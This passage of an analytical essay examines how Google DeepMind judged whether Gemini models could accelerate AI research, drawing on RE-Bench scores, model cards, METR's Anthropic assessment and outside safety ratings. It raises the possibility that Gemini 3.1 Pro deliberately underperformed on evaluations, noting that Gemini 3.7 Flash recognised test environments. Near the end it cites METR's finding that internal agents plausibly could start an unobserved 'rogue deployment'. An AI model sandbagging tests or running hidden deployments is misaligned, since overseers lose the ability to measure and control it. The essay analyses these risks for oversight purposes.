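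In November, Google had reported that Gemini 3 Pro was "substantially" below the alert threshold. In February, it omitted that word for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This may just have been for brevity, since Google also reported that the model was below the alert threshold for manipulation without indicating by how much. But the scores also suggest that the gap had narrowed, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.23 closer to the threshold if the threshold had not moved.

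Google also stopped giving a separate reason for its conclusion about acceleration. In November it had argued, weakly but explicitly, that a model below the warning line for automation could not yet accelerate AI progress substantially. In February it compared the average with one threshold "for the CCLs", plural, and gave no further argument.

### Deep Think and the standard mode

Google focused its full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro on Deep Think mode, and the score of 1.27 comes from that mode. The cyber results in the same card suggest that evaluating Deep Think may not be the tougher test, even though it spends more computation on each problem.

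Google DeepMind tested the model on cyber attacks with and without Deep Think. After accounting for the cost of computation, it found that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think. Even with a lot of computation, the model showed no higher capability with Deep Think.

RE-Bench limits time, not spending, so the extra cost matters less there. But slower thinking uses up more of the two hours, so the standard mode might have matched or beaten 1.27. Google reported no RE-Bench score for that mode. An alert threshold should be compared with the best result people can get from the model, so Google should have tested both modes on RE-Bench too.

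The misalignment tests raise a different doubt, which is whether the model could have underperformed on purpose. In Deep Think mode, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had consistently solved. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how closely people are watching it, and a model with more of it is better able to recognize a test and hold back. Google described its checks for deliberate underperformance in the Gemini 3 Pro report but reported no new ones in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. The model's results on other situational awareness challenges were inconsistent, and Google placed it below the alert threshold for misalignment as well.

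### How far away the threshold could be

Google has published four average scores for Gemini models on the five RE-Bench tasks.

| Model | Published result | Average | Mode | Google's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 0.73 | Standard | Alert threshold not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 0.96 | Deep Think | Short of the alert threshold |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 (score published in February 2026) | 1.04 | Apparently standard | "Substantially below" |
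| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 1.27 | Deep Think | "Beneath" |

If the threshold did not change between November and February, it is above 1.27, and Gemini 3 Pro was more than 0.23 below it. The scores don't show how high the threshold could be. The table uses three possible values to show how much depends on the missing threshold. Its last column uses two rates of progress: the gain from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, which took three months, and the slower gain between the two Deep Think results, which took almost seven months.

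| Threshold | Gemini 3 Pro's distance | Gemini 3.1 Pro's distance | Time until a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.03 | Under a month |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 3–5 months |
| 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 10–16 months |

A threshold of 1.3 is hard to reconcile with "substantially below", because Gemini 3 Pro would then have been little more than one upgrade away from an alert. Thresholds of 1.5 and 2.0 both seem possible.

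These extrapolations are rough, because although the model clearly improved, the pace of improvement is much less certain. The four results come from two modes, and Google ran at least 20 attempts per task for the 2.5 Deep Think model, 24 for Gemini 3 Pro and an unstated number for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A few lucky runs, or a large gain on a single task, could also account for much of the latest rise.

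The threshold may also have changed. It most likely stayed the same between November and February, because Google used version 3.0 of its framework both times and reported that no model had crossed it. But both critical levels had changed in September 2025, and from April 2026, under version 3.1, Google could update a threshold that a model had crossed. It is therefore reasonable to infer "above 1.27" for February 2026, but less so for any later date.

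Google nevertheless relied heavily on the result. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, it again wrote "we can assume" about its safety buffer, wording it had softened in June 2025. It promised to test at "a fixed cadence", without specifying the interval, and whenever it detected a significant jump in capability.

The next Gemini 3 card with its own ML research result came out almost six months later. At the two rates above, the average would have risen by another 0.27 to 0.43 in that time, to between 1.5 and 1.7. Google can express the warning line as a RE-Bench score, but no score corresponds to the critical level, "AI progress has substantially accelerated". We therefore can't tell from RE-Bench scores whether the safety buffer could absorb such a gain.

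### The Flash models of May to September

Google released four more Gemini 3 models in its Flash line between May and September 2026, but reported a new ML research result for only one of them. The dates come from Google DeepMind's index of model cards.

| Model | Card | ML research result | Source Google gave for details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | None of its own; relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro card |
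| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | None of its own; relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro card |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | Below the alert threshold; neither critical level reached; no score | A separate framework report |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | None of its own; relies on Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash card |

In the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), Google DeepMind said that the model "excels at agents and coding" but that, compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it had no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance with respect to frontier safety. The company was therefore "confident" that Gemini 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach any critical level.

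Google repeated the argument two months later in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). By then it was harder to believe, because the same card contains these results:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long software projects) | 12% | 37% | 49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (varied coding tasks) | 54.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% |
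| Terminal-bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 73.8% | 76.2% | 78.0% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash scored one and a half times as high on machine learning engineering, the skill RE-Bench tests, as the model whose result Google reused. It scored four times as high on long software projects. The other two gains were small, but the large ones were in the two skills that matter most for research, which are building models and keeping a long piece of work on track.

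Google has some possible defences. Its February evaluation used Deep Think mode, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro figures in this table are probably for the standard mode, so the gain over the model Google tested may be smaller than the table shows. Google also referred to "our assessments" of the new model, which may include RE-Bench runs that it did not publish. Version 3.1 of the framework requires a new assessment only if Google believes that a gain could materially undermine its earlier case for calling the risk acceptable. A model still far from the critical level can improve a great deal without undermining that case.

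Google wrote that there was no material increase in performance in the domains its framework covers, which include ML research. However, a jump from 42.6% to 63.9% on an ML engineering benchmark looks material. Google could reasonably have argued that the jump didn't matter, but to do so it would have had to publish how far below the threshold Gemini 3.1 Pro had been.

Google ran extra cyber tests on both models because earlier Gemini 3 models had crossed the cyber alert threshold. No model had crossed the alert threshold for ML research, so there was no similar trigger for extra tests in that area. That undisclosed threshold therefore determined both how much ML research testing the later models got and what Google concluded about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

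Neither card covers the new tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, although Google had adopted it in April. Google said only that the models were unlikely to reach any critical level.

### Gemini 3.7 Flash and the need for a human

Google ran a new assessment for its August release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model could handle separate coding tasks but could not link them into a complete research project unless a person stepped in. Google placed the model below the alert threshold and reported that it had reached neither critical level.

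The card includes no RE-Bench score and does not indicate whether RE-Bench still determined the threshold, so the series of average RE-Bench scores ends at 1.27. MLE-Bench, which Google had included in its general results in July, is also missing from the August list. Scores for related skills are still available, such as DeepSWE, which rose from 48.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 65.3%. Google referred readers to a separate framework report on Gemini 3.7 for more information.

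The stated reason is a good argument that the model can't automate a team's job, because the job consists of many linked tasks and a model that can't link them can't do it. The reason is also more informative than an average score, since it identifies the missing ability. But it gives hardly any reason to doubt that the model can accelerate research, because a researcher who uses the model can link the tasks herself.

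Google handled a similar situation differently for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had experts work with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and some of them got accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios tested. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold, but judged that it was still below the critical level, partly because some details came out only under "explicit expert steering".

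In both domains, the model could do many of the steps but needed a knowledgeable person to get from one to the next. Google raised an alert for weapons but not for ML research. If anything, the need for steering should reassure people more about weapons, because the critical level there concerns people with low to medium resources, who may have no expert to steer the model. An AI company has thousands of experts whose job is to do that.

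The ML research finding, as worded, describes what the model does without human help, whereas in the other test Google had experts use the model and learned how far they could get with it.

Google also worded the conclusions differently. For weapons, it wrote that it could "rule out" the critical level "with reasonable confidence". For ML research, it wrote only that the model does not reach the level. Google's rule for doubtful cases depends on whether the evidence can exclude a level, which the weapons conclusion addresses directly. The evidence for the ML research conclusion may be just as strong, but Google did not say how confident it was.

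Google also found that Gemini 3.7 Flash is "observant enough" to recognise a testing environment. Because the model could not get around the restrictions there, Google concluded that it had not reached the tracked level. The finding means that the model could also tell when it was taking Google's other tests. This doesn't show that it deliberately underperformed, but it makes checking for that more important than it was in 2025.

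Three weeks later, Google relied on these results for the next model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) contains no separate finding on ML research. Google described advances in software engineering and agentic work but again saw no material increase in the areas its framework covers. The comparison was at least with a model only 20 days older, while the assessment behind the Gemini 3.6 Flash card had been five months old.

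### Two findings on the pace of research

Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* on 13 October 2026, along with a post on its approach to safety and security for the model, by Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In the report, Google DeepMind assessed the critical and tracked levels in one section and then gave the risks from ML research a second, broader assessment of about five pages. The broader one has two findings:

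- "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D."
- "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved."

The October findings describe research as it is actually going, including the people, tools and computing limits involved, while the benchmark average of 1.27 describes what a model achieved alone on five short tasks. The findings come much closer to addressing whether AI has already sped up AI progress substantially, which is the question for acceleration level 1.

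The findings are compatible, because automating the coding speeds up a project only a little if the training run still takes three weeks.

"End-to-end" could also mean the time each project takes from start to finish, which would be less reassuring because that measure can miss a rise in research output. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six of them spent waiting for computers, and a researcher used to manage two projects at once. With AI doing much of the work in the other four weeks, she can now manage three. Each project still takes about ten weeks, but her output has risen by half, provided there is enough computing power for the third project. A measure of progress per year would capture that increase.

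What Finding 1 rules out also depends on the meaning of "significant". Acceleration level 1 requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If Google uses "significant" and "substantially" in the same sense, Finding 1 means that its models have not reached that level. If "significant" sets a lower bar, the finding is stronger, because it also rules out moderate acceleration.

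A third ambiguity is whether "AI R&D" in the finding means Google's own research or the whole field's. Google can measure its own research from its records, but it would need to know what happens inside its competitors to measure the field's.

### What records of research can settle

Suppose that Google has good records of how its researchers work. They would still answer some questions much better than others.

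| Question | RE-Bench score | Evidence from Google's own research |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do short research tasks alone? | Yes, directly | Only indirectly |
| Has AI sped up research so far? | No | Yes, if Google can separate AI from other causes |
| Will the newest model speed it up? | Weak evidence | Little, until researchers have used it for a while |
| Could the model replace a team? | Only if it scores very low | Only if Google tries to hand over a team's work |
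| Can outsiders check the answer? | Yes, by running the public tasks | Only with access to internal records |

Like Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon had had little time to affect research when it launched. The finding of "no significant acceleration" is therefore mainly about the Gemini 3 generation, and the more Gemini 4 improves on Gemini 3, the less the finding shows about Argon.

A steady pace can also hide a large contribution from AI. If research gets harder every year because the easy ideas have gone, progress should slow unless something compensates. Suppose a given advance now takes 30% more work than it did a year ago, and AI makes researchers 30% more productive. Progress would continue at the old rate, and Google could truthfully report no acceleration, even though it would already depend on AI to maintain that rate. Of the threat models Google has described, this case would involve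 the danger of depending on untrustworthy systems but not the danger of runaway progress.

Finding 2 is weaker evidence about the automation level than it may seem. The level depends on whether a model *can* fully automate a team's work at comparable cost, and people may remain involved either because the model fails without them or because company policy requires someone to sign off. An engineer who reads every change an AI system makes is involved even if she rejects only one in 500. Her rejection rate, and whether it is falling, would be much stronger evidence of the system's ability than her involvement is.

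Faisal (2026) has since reported, in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, that the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, stressed in an interview that humans would keep oversight of the process. If Google always intends to keep people involved, "humans remain involved" will stay true however capable the models become. Keeping people involved is a good safeguard, but it doesn't show how far away automation is.

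### Kavukcuoglu on recursive self-improvement

The same interview, which the *Financial Times* published on 29 November 2026, seems to conflict with Finding 1. According to Faisal, Kavukcuoglu said that advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to upgrade themselves, were a major factor in the laboratory's recent leap in capability and its rapid run of Gemini 4 releases. He did not claim that the process runs on its own. Faisal lists the work involved as designing architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging.

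Six weeks earlier, Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon had found no significant end-to-end acceleration. The gap in time explains little of the difference between that finding and Kavukcuoglu's remarks, because Gemini 4 Argon was the first of the releases he was talking about.

Part of the conflict may come from measuring different things. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November: Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Faisal describes them as variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth. A company can release variants of one generation faster without making faster scientific progress, for example if AI helps it adapt and debug a finished design.

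The claim about quality is harder to explain away. If AI was a major factor in a leap in capability, it contributed to progress, but how much is unclear. Perhaps AI made Google's research 25% faster, which an executive could fairly call major and a safety team could fairly call not significant. Google may also have made some of the leap by catching up with competitors. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why Is Gemini Suddenly Good Again?", 2026) notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis declared in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. A company that has fallen behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that already work elsewhere, even if the field as a whole isn't moving any faster.

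Both statements come from interested parties. After the SemiAnalysis report, Kavukcuoglu had good reason to present Google as a leader in the most talked-about area of AI. For Google's safety staff, a finding of substantial acceleration would have meant a critical level, stronger security and a safety case. The interview is a second-hand account of a general remark, so it can't overturn a written assessment. AI was doing part of the work according to both sources, so the main question is how large the effect was.

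Google's model cards contain a small hint that progress sped up in the summer. The DeepSWE score rose by about 12 points from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash, released 63 days later, and by almost 17 points from 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash, released 23 days after that. The gains on Terminal-bench 2.1 were 1.8 and 7.8 points. Two intervals on two benchmarks prove very little, especially as Google may have developed the models in parallel and chosen the launch dates for commercial reasons. A similar series covering several years and many tests would be real evidence for or against Finding 1, and outsiders could compile it without Google's help.

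### The comparison with Anthropic

On 5 November, METR, the organisation that created RE-Bench, published an assessment of this sort for a competitor, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR had access to internal information and investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its main finding, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With less certainty, METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research.

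By late 2026, within a month of each other, Google had reported no significant acceleration and METR had given a central estimate of a doubling at Anthropic. Both can be right if Finding 1 covers only Google, because Anthropic may have had better models for this work or used them more heavily. If Finding 1 was meant to describe the whole field, METR's result is strong evidence against it. The result also weakens the argument, which has supported Google's conclusions since 2025, that doubling the pace of AI progress is so hard that a negative finding is probably right even when the evidence for it is weak.

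METR used internal evidence to put a number on acceleration. It compared the rate of progress in two periods, one of them a baseline with fixed dates, and then asked separately how much of the difference came from AI. A claim about acceleration needs both steps. The range of 1.3 to 3 is imprecise, even with good access. Google might call a speed-up at the lower end insignificant, but nobody would say that of one at the upper end.

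Anthropic's safety policy requires much the same evidence. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's threshold is crossed when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. She concluded from the public version of the report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold.

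Version 3.0 of Google's framework removed "e.g. 2x" and the 2020–2024 baseline from its acceleration level, which has had no such figure since. A doubling like the one at Anthropic would have matched the old example almost exactly, if progress from March 2024 to October 2025 was at least as fast as in Google's baseline years. Anthropic's threshold also applies when the company only expects the speed-up, whereas Google's requires the speed-up to have happened. The same internal evidence could therefore lead Anthropic to declare a threshold crossed some time before Google had to.

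## How outside reviewers rated Google's findings and evidence

Most outside reviewers work from what a company publishes, which gives them far less information than METR had at Anthropic. Their ratings often combine three questions about a finding: whether it is correct, whether readers can check it, and whether the company followed its own framework. The answers can differ. For example, Google was probably right that Gemini 3 Pro could not automate a research team, but its report did not give readers enough information to check this.

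### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The institute collects evidence, and a panel of outside experts uses it to assign letter grades in six areas. One area, Risk Assessment, includes tests for dangerous capabilities.

In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Google DeepMind got a C- with a score of 1.76, behind Anthropic (2.64) and OpenAI (2.10). The institute's announcement, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), named risk assessment as one of the areas where dangerous gaps remained across the industry. Google's grade rose to a C in the winter edition that December, which covered eight companies (Cumming, 2025), and Fortune (2025) reported that it was again in the top three. In July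 2026 it got another C, with a score of 2.01.

The rise from 1.76 to 2.01 doesn't show that Google's ML research disclosures improved, because the scores average six areas, most of them unrelated to ML research, and the institute changed some of its indicators and companies between the two scores. The evidence sheets behind the grades are more useful for judging those disclosures.

For the July 2025 sheet, the Future of Life Institute read the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview card. It said the ML research section had a "high level of detail" and included numerical results, human and AI baselines, and a classification under Google's framework. It rated Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4 Opus as equally detailed and OpenAI's on o3 as "moderate to high". But OpenAI also had an outside evaluation of this area from METR. The institute found nothing on AI research from the other four companies.

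Google deserved the praise by that comparison. But the card's section, though detailed, lacked the alert threshold, which readers need, and the card gave two performance figures that were hard to reconcile. The institute recorded neither problem. Its sheet shows what kinds of information each company provided, which is reasonable to collect for seven companies, but it doesn't show whether that information supports the conclusion.

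### The 2026 grades

Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, based on evidence available by 3 June. The index used 37 indicators with no fixed weights. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

Google got a C+ for Risk Assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI. On the panel's scale, a C means partial assessments with little external input, and a B means robust assessments with limited external review. The grade covers six indicators, from dangerous capability tests to bug bounties, and the capability tests span five kinds of risk, so it is unclear how much ML research contributed to the C+.

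The institute drew its ML research entry for Google from the Gemini 3.1 Pro card and the older Gemini 3 Pro report. The entry listed RE-Bench, the two omitted tasks, METR's scaffold and the outside tests for sabotage of AI research. It also summarised Google's argument that low performance on these narrow tasks makes meaningful acceleration unlikely. But it left out Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score of 1.27, so a panellist who relied on the entry would not have learned that the score was no longer low.

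Another problem with combining the two documents is that the sabotage tests come from the Gemini 3 Pro report, so they describe the previous model. The institute noted that it had used this report, but it didn't separate the two models' evidence within the entry.

The entries for Google's two main competitors are more revealing than the grade:

| Company and model | Main evidence on AI research in the 2026 Index |
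|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Whether capabilities had been improving twice as fast as before; judgement from daily use inside the company; staff surveys as supporting evidence |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Internal coding tasks and Kaggle competitions; 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments; 20 internal problems that had each cost at least a day |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Five public RE-Bench tasks; outside sabotage tests, from the previous model's report |

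Anthropic and OpenAI both used evidence from their own research. Anthropic also ran task-based tests, but did not base its decision on them. The institute found no such evidence in the Google documents it read. One panellist praised Anthropic's tests of autonomous research, while the published comments on Google are about its less detailed model cards and the lack of a "formal audit".

None of this shows whether Google's finding was correct. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

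Its C grade for Google's safety framework also doesn't show whether Google followed the framework. Panellists objected that the policy didn't make clear who could stop a release, that it had no audit mechanism, and that Google had in effect dropped its earlier commitment to pause. They also complained that thresholds across the industry are rarely numerical, and the threshold for acceleration level 1 is not. When the institute asked Google about compliance, Google answered that everything the framework required for the risks Google had detected was "fully implemented and operational".

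In the survey, Google disclosed for the first time that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and acknowledged that the model card had not mentioned them. The institute's grading sheet still gives Google credit for describing all such changes in the model's documentation. Google had selected that answer itself because, it said, its full reports contain this detail. It added that it regarded Gemini 3 Pro as its last "new" flagship for framework purposes, which probably explains why it published no full report for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changes this small probably had little effect on the RE-Bench average.

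### Other ratings and studies

SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators and some evidence from SaferAI, but its own panel assigned the grades. Because the two projects overlap, agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations. Both projects assess whether a company turns its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds that trigger a response. This is a good test of Google's policy, but it doesn't show whether Google judged a particular model correctly.

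MIT's AI Agent Index is a catalogue of AI agents, and its entry on the Gemini app draws on the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Under "autonomy", the entry lists RE-Bench and repeats Google's conclusion that the model had crossed neither level, but gives no rating of its own. Google had answered "Likely no" on uplift, and the entry drops the "likely", as Google's own summary table did. Readers who see the same unqualified conclusion in both places might mistake the entry for independent confirmation.

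Among studies of release documents, Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026) came closest to asking whether readers can check a finding. The study, published on the author's own site, compares eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Samadi looked for documents that connect the model version tested to the measurement, threshold, mitigations, remaining risk and release decision, with no step missing. Samadi rated Anthropic's Claude 4 card and Meta's Muse Spark report highest. The Gemini 3 Pro card and framework report were strong "when read as a stack", in Samadi's judgment, but covered remaining risk less thoroughly than Meta's report.

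Samadi's main analysis does not assess the ML research finding, but the same method is easy to apply to it. Doing so shows that Google's documents link the model version to the measurement without disclosing the threshold or naming the body responsible for the release decision. The documents may be strong as a whole, but for ML research, readers have to take the decisive step on trust.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), from GovAI and the University of Oxford, warned that capability benchmarks, the kind of evidence Google relied on, may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research in practice. They did not rate Google itself, but proposed tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. That share should rise if AI is replacing researchers, but it would also rise if a company simply bought more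 chips. One such measure therefore isn't conclusive, but a set of them would be more direct evidence about acceleration than RE-Bench is.

These reviews answered different questions, and none of them reran Google's tests or examined its internal evidence.

| Review | Gemini documents read | Is the finding correct? | Can readers check it? | Did Google follow its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 sheet | Gemini 2.5 Pro preview card | Not examined | Rated the level of detail | Not examined |
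| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Gemini 3 Pro report | Assumed Google's reports were truthful | Graded together with other risks | Published Google's own answer |
| AI Agent Index | Gemini 2.5 Pro card | Repeated Google's conclusion | Not rated | Not examined |
| Samadi | Gemini 3 Pro card and report | Not examined | Rated the documents as a whole | Not examined |

Commentators on single reports said more about whether Google's findings were correct. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, accepted the Gemini 3 Pro finding. Critics of the missing model cards in 2025 asked whether Google had kept its public commitments, a separate question from whether it had followed its framework.

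### What METR did at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much more an outsider can learn with internal data. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data included staff surveys and results for unreleased models.

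The estimate of a rough doubling came from several steps:

1. METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
2. It varied the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.
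3. It added models from other developers, which lowered the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.
4. It looked for causes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

If AI accounts for 80% of an increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. If the true increase is only to 1.4, the same share gives about 1.3. The range of estimates was therefore still wide after eleven weeks inside the company. METR's benchmarks also mostly cover tasks with clear answers.

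Readers can't check much of this themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have to trust METR, but they no longer rely only on Anthropic, which has an interest in the findings.

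METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports, and there it assessed the questions separately. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. It objected to a small, loosely worded staff survey and to an argument that overlooked how much AI research could accelerate before it is fully automated. Google's argument for Gemini 3 Pro also overlooks this possible acceleration.

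METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The August review also shows why access to the private version matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded much more certain than the analysis behind it. Outsiders can't tell from published documents alone whether Google's internal assessment became more certain when its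 answer on acceleration changed from "Likely no" to "No".

### Has anyone had similar access at Google?

METR has had access to Google's internal models, but to study misalignment risks rather than to review Google's findings about AI research. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies and to non-public information, including how the companies used those models. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people knowing.

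METR's pilot is the closest known equivalent at Google. It shows that Google will let an outside group see unreleased models and internal usage information, which is part of what an assessor of research acceleration would need. But METR designed the pilot to study whether agents might act against their developers, and the assessment window was one month for four companies. METR spent eleven weeks studying the pace of research at Anthropic alone.

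METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026 and none of a Google report. This is only weak evidence that METR has not reviewed one, because the list also omits the November assessment of Anthropic itself. There is no known published estimate of research acceleration at Google like METR's for Anthropic, and Google's October 2026 finding of "no significant end-to-end acceleration" relies on Google's own account.

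### Google's external testing and its reasons

Google described its external testing in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. The testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro were Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and they covered weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google did not list ML research separately, though loss of control may include tests for sabotage. The longest continuous access was two to three weeks. Testers used the model without the safety filters relevant to their subject, and Google did not log their work.

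Google pays its testers, but says that payment never depends on their conclusions and that it checks their independence beforehand. It publishes only high-level summaries, which it considers appropriate for the risks involved, and makes the final decision on what they include.

These terms suit tests for weapons risks better than tests for research acceleration. Removing safety filters makes a large difference when a model would otherwise refuse to discuss pathogens, but very little when the task is to speed up a training script. For ML research, a tester would gain more from extra time, Google's internal tools and records of how its researchers use Gemini.

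The case for publishing only summaries also depends on what is being withheld. Details of a weapons test could help an attacker, but publishing an alert threshold on a benchmark that has been public since 2024 seems unlikely to endanger anyone. Competitors could learn from data on the pace of Google's research, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence for the same reason. But Anthropic still allowed METR to publish a numerical estimate with its range, so commercial secrecy need not rule out an independent estimate.

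Google took part in the survey, which four of the nine companies did not, and used it to defend its testing and its compliance with the framework. The panel still recommended an independent audit, which an Illinois law, SB 315, may bring about. From 2028, the law requires large frontier developers, which should include Google, to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will see unredacted documents and judge whether the developer has substantially met its framework obligations, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. This would be a real check on whether Google follows its own rules, but an auditor could still find full compliance with an alert threshold that Google had set too high.
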